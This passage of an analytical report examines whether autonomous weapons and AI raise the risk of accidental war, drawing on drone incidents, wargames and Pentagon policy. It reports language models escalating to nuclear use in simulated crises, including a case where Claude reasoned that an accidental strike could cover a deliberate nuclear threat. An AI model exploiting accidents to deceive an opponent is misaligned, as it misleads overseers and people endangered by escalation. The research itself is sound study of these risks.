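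Neither side could prove its version to the other, and they never agreed on the cause. They ended the crisis with a letter in which the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. China could present the letter as an apology, while the United States denied responsibility for the collision. This suggests that governments can settle a dispute without agreeing on what happened, as long as each can give its own public an acceptable account.

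Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, the United States said it had stayed over international waters, and both published coordinates in support. President Trump said he found it hard to believe the attack was intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had made a mistake. But the Guards openly claimed the shootdown and called it a clear message. If Trump believed what he said, he may have misjudged Iran's intent, but that belief made restraint easier.

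Trump nevertheless approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries that evening. By his own account, he called them off ten minutes before they were due because a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He said a person on board would have made a big difference. A Guards commander claimed that Iran had chosen not to fire on a nearby American aircraft carrying 35 people. If that is true, both governments treated the absence of a crew as important.

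On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the United States, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one of them struck its propeller, and its operators then brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said that the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that the harassment was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the United States released video from the drone on 16 March.

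The drone's video made Russia's denial hard to believe. It showed a fighter approaching and releasing fuel, and then, after the picture cut out and returned, a bent propeller blade. But the Reaper was remotely piloted and transmitted video to its operators. A drone operating without a link would have lost its recording in the Black Sea, and both governments would have had much less evidence.

In all three incidents, leaders did not have to respond at once because neither side stood to lose much of its military strength by waiting, and no second attack followed. The two sides could also communicate, although in 2001 American officials complained that China was slow to answer their calls. All three incidents involved surveillance aircraft. If the 2001 collision had involved bombers during a dispute over an imminent invasion, waiting might have seemed much riskier.

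### Whether empty cockpits lower the stakes

The 2019 case is the best evidence that losing a drone is easier to tolerate than losing people. Later events in the same confrontation fit this view. On 27 December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it two days later. Within a week, after the militia's supporters had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran retaliated with the missile strikes that preceded the shootdown of flight 752. The American response was much stronger than in June, when the United States cancelled its strikes after losing a drone, although the contractor's death was not the only thing that had changed since then.

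Morgan and colleagues argue that the pressure to escalate is weaker before any blood has been shed, because leaders do not feel that they must win to justify their losses. Kunertova likewise cites research suggesting that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

These arguments concern the loss of a drone, as in 2019 and 2023. In the example at the start of this section, a drone instead kills twelve people, and B has no reason to mourn them less because the drone had no pilot. The absence of a crew could even remove a source of restraint. China could question the EP-3's crew and hold them as leverage, which gave both governments a reason to negotiate, but B would have nobody to question.

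Governments may also take more risks when they stand to lose only machines. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes offensive war politically easier. They expect this to make low-intensity conflicts more likely between countries of similar strength, and such conflicts can grow. More frequent incidents may offset any reduction in the chance that each one escalates. If an incident with a drone is one-fifth as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, but governments tolerate ten times as many, the total risk of escalation doubles.

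Nobody has reliable numbers for this calculation. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) notes that existing research suggests uncrewed weapons might influence leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but that the effect remains unclear. Although there is some evidence that losing a drone is less dangerous than losing a crewed aircraft, there is no good evidence that a world with more drones would have fewer wars.

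### The trouble with learning from crises that ended well

The incidents of 2001, 2019 and 2023 are familiar examples partly because none of them led to war. When a clash does lead to war, historians usually study it as the beginning of that war, and often attribute the war to deeper causes. A collection of crises that ended peacefully leaves out these clashes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often crises escalate.

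Three cases would provide little evidence about the risk even if they were a random sample. If every such incident had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, all three would end without war 73 per cent of the time, and if the chance were 1 per cent, 97 per cent of the time. The three outcomes therefore barely help to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk, although the difference would matter a great deal to countries that expect dozens of incidents.

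The picture is more worrying when it includes cases that ended badly. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by accident. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and Morgan and colleagues write that this contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. The two countries were already at war, so the accident escalated an existing conflict.

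The Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964 is closer to the situation the premise describes. On 2 August, North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox. Two days later, the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, fired for hours at what their crews took to be a second attack. There was no second attack, but the crews were relying on radar and sonar on a dark night in bad weather. Within hours, the captain commanding the patrol reported that many of the contacts looked doubtful and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities anyway, and on 7 August Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

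False sensor readings have therefore led a government to escalate, even though someone with direct knowledge raised doubts in time. The error may not have been decisive, because Johnson's advisers had drafted a similar resolution months earlier and the United States might well have entered the war on another occasion. An autonomous weapon's mistaken report could likewise give a government the reason to fight that it was already looking for.

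Writers who warn about accidental war also choose which cases to discuss. Morgan and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who documented accidents with American nuclear forces during the Cold War that could have caused escalation, at least during a crisis. None led to war, which Morgan and colleagues find encouraging for escalation control, but they also point out that the accidents happened despite intense concern about safety. A fair estimate of how often such accidents lead to war would require a list of all serious military accidents between rivals, including ones that both governments kept quiet, and no such list exists.

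### The dispute over crisis stability

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread easily and to increase both crisis instability and the risk of escalation. Burgess Laird reaches much the same conclusion about confrontations between the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). James Johnson, whom Kunertova cites, is among those who worry that AI could amplify existing dangers in nuclear command and control and cause an accidental confrontation. A common concern in this literature is the combination of very fast weapons and leaders who fear losing their forces.

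Kunertova is less alarmed, finding that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, and that governments will respond to an attack's effects whether or not AI was involved. Experts at a workshop in Washington discussed how NATO might respond to a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They tended to favour diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. To them, the important factors were the choice of target, the physical damage and whether people died. They considered enemy troops near a border more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm.

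But Kunertova also accepts much of the case for the premise. She writes that speed, opacity and autonomy leave more room for misperception, and that complex AI systems can make it harder to judge who was responsible and what they intended. Her most plausible scenario has low escalation risks, while a less likely and more dangerous one includes flash wars. She and her project colleagues based these findings on published sources, interviews, a single closed workshop and scenarios. The experts discussed a hypothetical attack in calm surroundings, without the anger that real deaths would cause.

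The evidence that AI is destabilising has similar limits. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers had explored this claim only through literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames that were not designed to evaluate strategy. This leaves the size of the risk unknown and gives no reason to assume it is small.

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are partly answering different questions. Kunertova's main finding is about how governments respond once they know what an attack did, while the pessimists focus more on what governments believe and fear before then. Her finding is reassuring if a drone crashes into empty sea, but much less so in the case of the sunken patrol boat. If deaths and damage determine the response, B may retaliate for twelve dead sailors much as it would after an ordinary missile attack, even if A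 explains that a machine chose the target.

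## What wargames and simulated crises have shown

Researchers simulate crises between armed states because they can't experiment with real ones. In a wargame, players take the roles of commanders or leaders, choose actions, and learn the results from a referee or a set of rules. A game can reveal a sequence of events that its designers had not thought of, such as an automatic response before either government knows about the first shot, but it can't show how likely that sequence is in the real world.

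If a wargame is played only once and an autonomous weapon starts a fight, the true rate for that game could be 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Playing more games would narrow the range, but they would still measure only what happens after the designers' chosen crisis has begun. The yearly risk of war also depends on how often such crises occur, which the games don't measure. If half of all games end in war, the risk is about 5 per cent a year if real crises of that kind happen once in ten years, and 0.5 per cent if they happen once in a hundred.

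Players may also behave differently from real leaders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because political and military questions require different information. A combat game needs facts such as missile ranges, while an escalation game has to represent what each government fears.

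### Autonomy settings as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, reports a wargame in which players could adjust the autonomy settings of their weapons. During the conflict, they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation.

A player who lets weapons fire without approval makes a threat more believable by giving up some of the ability to hold back. Schelling analysed this kind of commitment, which works only if the opponent knows the weapons can fire without approval. A player can announce this in a game, but a real navy's rival can't see the software and may not believe the announcement. If the rival doesn't believe it, the navy has accepted a higher risk of an unwanted shot without deterring the rival.

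RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In the response-ratio model described earlier, a machine that missed such a signal would keep responding at the same rate after its opponent began to back down.

This single exploratory game shows that people who can choose autonomy settings may use them to make threats, which is easy to overlook when thinking about autonomy only as a technical matter. It does not show how often escalation would occur. Burgess Laird, one of the researchers, published a separate warning about autonomous weapons and crisis stability in the same year, so the two publications should not count as independent evidence.

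### When the rival's AI is unknown

In early 2023, CSIS ran the two tabletop exercises reported in *Algorithmic Stability* as a randomised experiment. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised an imaginary country, Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike.

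The researchers randomly split the players into two groups whose briefings differed only in one part of the intelligence estimate. One group learned how extensively Purple used AI in its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple had such systems. Purple's moves followed a script that the players did not know about. After an initial crisis, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four of Green's military advisers. It then attacked Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

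The two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded to the initial crisis or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation after each attack. In the last round, however, the group that knew less about Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks. Its members hoped that stronger attacks would make up for their poor intelligence and end the fighting.

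CSIS presents the first result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion because both groups faced a rival with AI, so it tested the effect of knowing about that AI. Testing the effect of AI itself would require a group whose rival had none, which CSIS suggests adding in future work.

The sample was also too small to rule out sizeable effects. If the true share of players who considered nuclear escalation likely were 30 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other, an experiment with 14 or 15 players per group would miss the difference about four times in five. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their answers were not fully independent, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

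The more worrying result is uncertain too. CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them would look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Still, the result has a plausible explanation, since players who didn't know what they were facing had a reason to attack harder.

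The discussions also showed that an attempt to slow the fighting could cause mistakes by leaving software with outdated information. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered spoofing and confusing the software that helped its leaders analyse the crisis, partly to slow the fighting down. Some players in the other group worried that attacking Purple's communications would deprive its software of current information and lead it to give worse advice.

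### A weapon that fails in the Taiwan Strait

A Stanford University game is closer to the subject because an AI-enabled weapon fails in it. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional crisis in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts meet many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Teams of experts play the president's national security advisers.

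In the first move, each team recommends a response and decides how the ships may use the new weapon. The researchers randomly vary the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew has trained. In the second move, every team learns that the president used the weapon, that it did not perform as intended, and that it killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers also randomly vary whether China then escalates or tries to maintain the status quo, and the team chooses what to do next.

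An early version of the paper covers 107 participants in 21 teams, with two or three teams for each combination of conditions. China's behaviour affected what the teams did, while the crew's training had no clear effect. The weapon's accuracy seemed to make some difference, but there were too few teams to be sure.

The effect of China's behaviour fits the argument that a government's actions after an accident can calm or worsen a crisis. But these teams advised the country whose weapon had failed, and they knew it had failed. China's reaction was scripted. The game therefore leaves out the most important step in the sixth premise, in which the country under attack tries to work out whether anyone ordered the attack.

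### Language models as players

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the game with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce written answers. Each model simulated whole teams of advisers and their discussions in 80 games.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 available actions about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 matched the teams on 8. GPT-3.5 was more willing than people to let the weapon fire by itself, while GPT-4 preferred to use it only for automated targeting. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results, so the models did a poor job of simulating people with different views.

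The researchers also tested removing the president's priorities from the briefing. These were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100 when the priorities were included. Perhaps it fired more often despite the instruction to avoid escalation because it gave more weight to the first two priorities.

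Earlier work by Rivera and colleagues tested five language models on military and diplomatic decisions, and is summarised in a policy brief by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its behaviour. This suggests that such training encourages restraint, but the evidence is weak because that one model may have differed from the others in other ways.

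Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds found in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that all eight models they tested recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, the United Kingdom and France than for China and Russia. If two rival governments used the same model as an adviser, this bias might push one harder toward escalation than the other.

### The King's College London tournament

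*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment, a King's College London tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

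The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, hidden from the models, and used these numbers to define four levels of nuclear escalation. Nuclear signalling, which starts at 125, includes putting nuclear weapons "under consideration" or moving them forward. Tactical use starts at 450, strategic threats at 850, and strategic nuclear war is 1,000. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

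| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Reports of the study often mention a figure of 95 per cent, which can refer to two results. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level for tactical use in 95 per cent. Computer Weekly gives both figures, but describes the second as the models launching nuclear strikes.

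The second figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. The option of targeting the enemy's major cities and demanding surrender has a value of 850, which is above the level for tactical nuclear use, even though no weapon is fired. Payne writes that models three times made strategic threats of this kind when no one had crossed the nuclear threshold. Depending on how he counted those games, the share with nuclear strikes could be somewhat lower, though still very high.

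The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne found this striking, but it is less surprising given that conceding usually meant losing territory.

Twelve of the games had deadlines, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the level for tactical use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one situation may not be in another. But the deadlines came with different stories, and in one of these the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure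 from that of the story.

### Accidents in the tournament

Payne's tournament also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the model that had the accident received notice that the action was unintended, so its opponent had to choose a response without that information.

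Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, mostly because of the rules. The tournament had roughly 13 nuclear-level actions per game. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, about 75 per cent of games will include at least one. If the chance is 15 per cent, about 88 per cent will.

Two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the program raised both to an all-out attack. In the third, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately. A small error does much more damage when both sides are already near the top of the escalation scale, and this is probably true of people too.

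The models did not always try to explain their accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent might think both were part of a plan. A real government might also stay silent about an autonomous weapon's mistake if the mistake had usefully frightened its rival. Its silence would encourage the misunderstanding that the sixth premise describes.

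These accidents are still a limited test of that premise. Both of GPT-5.2's accidental attacks came on the last turn of a game, so the opponent had no chance to misread them. The program also escalated actions at random and did not simulate a faulty sensor that both sides could investigate.

### Whether the models or the rules cause escalation

League and Dawson had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, and both countries again avoided escalation. In the third, the researchers told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

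League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, too few to estimate a rate of nuclear use but enough to show that the high rate in Payne's tournament does not apply to every game. If 95 per cent of games in their first two versions led to nuclear strikes, the chance of even two games in a row without any would be only 1 in 400.

League and Dawson's result does not explain the difference. Their players set their own goals in the first two versions and could describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu in a game with rules for winning. League and Dawson don't name the model they used, which may also matter. They mention another explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, which is that language models learn from texts containing far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation.

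The best current guess is that goals and rules account for much of the escalation, and the models for some of it. In Payne's tournament, the three models behaved quite differently under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. In the Stanford game, changing the president's instructions changed how often the same model opened fire.

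League and Dawson propose to settle the question with a few hundred games, using one version of one model in one scenario. The model would receive a goal in half of the games and set its own in the rest. Within each half, it would choose from a menu in some games and choose freely in the others. With 200 games divided equally among the four combinations, the experiment would usually detect a difference of about 20 percentage points from either change.

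Running the same model many times won't remove a constant bias, however, just as more readings didn't correct the misaligned radar described earlier. League and Dawson found a possible example in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. It seems to have repeated history instead of responding to events. The results of a thousand such games would describe that model's behavior very precisely but might be wrong about anyone else's.

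### Why these experiments say little about weapons

In most of these studies, a language model plays a national leader. The software on an armed drone has a different job and doesn't weigh whether backing down will make its country look weak. How readily a language model threatens nuclear war is therefore no guide to how often a drone will mistake a fishing boat for a warship.

The studies are more relevant to what happens after a weapon has fired. A government might ask a language model to summarise reports of an attack and suggest a response. If the model tends to treat ambiguous events as tests of resolve, its advice could make strategic miscalculation more likely. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also examines government decisions, with scenarios on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

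In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules of a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Their games simulated fights between companies, which usually have 100 to 200 soldiers each. Such a game can show how autonomous vehicles affect a small battle, but not how the two governments would interpret it.

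### An experiment that would test the whole chain

A better experiment would connect bad data, weapons and governments in one game. Two countries, A and B, would patrol a simulated strait with armed drones. Separate groups of programmers would write each side's software without seeing the other side's rules. Officers would supervise the drones, and teams of experienced officials in other rooms would play the two governments. The officials would know only what their officers and sensors reported.

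The organisers would vary three things at random:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Cause of the first shot | A sensor fault, a false track planted by a third country, or a real order to attack |
| Control of the weapons | A person approves each attack, or the drones fire by themselves |
| A's behaviour afterwards | Silence, an explanation, or an explanation and a visible withdrawal |

Some games have to include a real order to attack. Otherwise, a team that assumed every attack was an accident would always be right, and the experiment would reward a habit that could be disastrous in a real war. The organisers would also need games in which nothing goes wrong, to find out how often the teams start a fight anyway. In games with a sensor fault or a false track, they would record how often the officers or the drones stopped the mistake before it led to a shot.

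After each attack, both governments would write down how likely they thought it was that the other side's leaders had ordered it. The organisers would know the truth, so they could measure miscalculation separately from escalation.

Playing every game from beginning to end would be wasteful. Suppose 40 per cent of data errors lead to a wrong shot, half of those shots set off an automatic reply, governments misread 30 per cent of the resulting exchanges, and half of those misreadings lead to a decision to escalate. Only 3 per cent of the games that begin with an error would then go through all four steps. The organisers could simulate the sensors and weapons thousands of times on a computer and give a sample of the incidents to human teams. They would still need some complete games, because a false alarm early in a crisis may lead commanders to loosen their rules later.

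The human part would remain expensive. Suppose that governments misread 20 per cent of unintended attacks when a person fired and 40 per cent when a drone fired by itself. The organisers would need about 80 teams for each condition, or 160 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. The early version of the Stanford study had 21 teams. Language models could cheaply stand in for the missing players, but researchers would first have to show that the models misread attacks the way people do.

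## Limits on the weapons and rules between adversaries

Nobody has measured how often a data error leads to war, but a government can lower the risk without that figure. Several things have to go wrong in sequence, so a safeguard that reliably stops one of them can prevent war. Most safeguards also make a weapon less useful in a real attack, which is why armed forces don't adopt them all.

| Safeguard | What it makes less likely | Main cost |
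|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Accidental errors and single-sensor tricks | Price, weight and sometimes more missed threats |
| Holding fire when uncertain | Attacks on misidentified objects | Some real attackers get through |
| Testing against active deception | Successful manipulation | Time, test ranges and skilled testers |
| Limits on area, time, targets and ammunition | A long series of wrong attacks | Less force when the threat is real |
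| Varied software across a fleet | The same fault in every weapon | More programs to build and test |
| Automatic pauses | Attacks that outrun human correction | A gap the enemy can exploit |
| No automatic reply to a first shot | Two systems amplifying an error | A damaged ship may be unable to reply later |

### Guarding against bad data

Adding a sensor reduces false alarms, but the benefit depends on how the software combines the reports. Suppose each sensor detects 90 per cent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless objects, and the sensors' errors are independent.

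| Rule for raising an alarm | Real threats detected | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 97% | 0.03% |

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms a hundredfold, but the system then misses nearly one real threat in five. A system with three sensors raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer real threats than one with a single sensor. The extra sensors add expense and weight and use more electrical power, and the improvement is smaller than the table shows if the sensors share a weakness.

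How readily a weapon should hold fire depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that a threat is real, *F* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of missing a real threat, firing is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

How sure a weapon should be before it fires depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. To use invented figures, suppose a ship is tracking a possible missile. Missing a real one might do 95 units of harm, and wasting an interceptor on a false alarm might do 5, so the ship should fire at anything more than 5 per cent likely to be a missile. If the track could also be an airliner, a wrong shot might do 500 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 84 per cent. For a drone on a peacetime patrol, a wrong attack might do 95 units of harm and a missed target only 5, so it should attack only if it is more than 95 per cent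 sure. No single threshold can suit all three cases, so commanders need to be able to change it, but a frightened commander may lower it too far. An enemy can also make real missile launchers look unfamiliar so that a cautious weapon holds fire.

In testing against active deception, skilled people try to trick the weapon before an enemy does. This can work well against known tricks. In the RAND study, retraining a model on radar images with reflectors almost cancelled the reflectors' effect. But testers can only try deceptions they have thought of, and a later software update may bring back a weakness they fixed.

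### Limiting how far a mistake can spread

A time limit reduces the number of wrong targets a weapon encounters. In the hypothetical example at the start, a faulty seeker encountered a transmitter it would attack by mistake an average of once every ten hours of searching. At that rate, the chance of at least one such encounter is 91 per cent in a 24-hour patrol and 5 per cent in a half-hour patrol.

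Some limits are also harder to defeat than others. An enemy can defeat a limit on area by spoofing the weapon's navigation. A time limit is harder to defeat if the weapon uses an internal clock that it doesn't reset from satellite signals. False signals can't increase the number of missiles a drone carries. For a patrol during a crisis, carrying few missiles may therefore be the most dependable limit, although the drone will run out sooner if it meets a real attack.

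Running different software on different weapons limits how many of them a single fault can affect, but makes it more likely that at least one program has a fault. In the earlier example of 100 air-defence posts, a single program had a 1 per cent chance of a fault that made every post fire at a harmless aircraft. Suppose instead that four different programs run 25 posts each, and each program has its own independent 1 per cent chance of such a fault. The average number of wrong shots is still one, and the chance of all 100 posts firing falls to one in 100 million. But the chance of at least one wrong shot rises from 1 per cent to 3.9 per cent, so varied software is poor protection where a single shot could start a war.

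A better use of variety for that purpose is to put two different programs in each weapon and let it fire only when both agree. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of them, far more than independent errors would produce, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Requiring two programs to agree is still safer than relying on one, but not by as much as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

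An automatic pause gives people time to step in, as the five-second halt in futures trading did in 2010. An opponent who knows about the pause can attack during it. Designers can reduce this risk by pausing only attacks on ships, aircraft and launchers, while the weapon keeps intercepting missiles that are about to hit.

The same distinction helps with the rule against automatic replies. If A's ships intercept missiles automatically but leave any attack on the apparent launcher to a person, A wastes only an interceptor on a false missile track. The drawback is that a real launcher can fire again while the person decides. For most warships in peacetime that risk seems acceptable, particularly if other ships nearby could still respond later.

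None of these measures helps an attacked government understand what happened, though records might if they survive. Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the military ethicist Joseph Chapa, testifying to a congressional commission, urged policymakers to ask whether investigators can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards.

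### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains several of these safeguards. Developers must rigorously check a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions. The tests must give the department enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an adversary who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures, so the directive covers deliberate deception as well as accidents.

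The weapon also has to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A similar group has to approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

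The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, although they still need testing. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks and that strike objects rather than people. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. These are the weapons that would face each other in the disputed strait of the earlier examples. Because they are exempt, senior officials may never discuss what would happen if two of them met.

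The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities or to unarmed vehicles, so other rules would have to limit automated cyber counterattacks.

Even Pentagon staff have misunderstood how much the directive forbids. In 2021 an army colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons said that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may mean only deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

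### Whether the rules changed in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. No update appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. On 16 September, Defense News still cited the 2023 directive as the department's policy.

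The memorandum criticizes earlier governments for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A new directive could loosen the reviews while keeping the technical requirements.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing the change publicly. Bloomberg saw the text, and its report is republished in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine passage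 is about the future.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If enacted, this would make that part of the directive harder to change, but the phrase would still be vague.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.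 The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and these guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09. But if nobody monitors a deployed system, its designers may not learn that conditions now differ from those they tested.

Review also leaves troops waiting for weapons they need. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, officials must treat delays in approval as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for a defence that soldiers need now, but for an autonomous weapon the material change may be in the opponent's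 software, where no American reviewer would see it.

### Aegis, Patriot and the limits of practice

High-reliability theory offers a more optimistic view of complex systems than Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where serious accidents were rarer than the hazards seemed to suggest. They found that the people working there practised constantly, treated small errors as warnings, and let whoever was closest to a problem stop the work.

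Scharre's comparison of two American weapons systems suggests that safety depends heavily on how an organisation uses its automation. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot can both fire automatically at incoming missiles. Aegis crews write rules for each mission that set which kinds of track the system may engage and how much human approval each needs. They test and rehearse these rules, and can block a launch by hand. The Patriot crews of 2003 relied much more on the system's automated decisions.

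After the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard in 1963, the US Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to inspect and certify the parts that keep water out. It has not lost a certified submarine since. Certifying autonomous weapons is a different problem, because an adversary can look for flaws in the inspection, while sea pressure at a given depth is the same on every dive.

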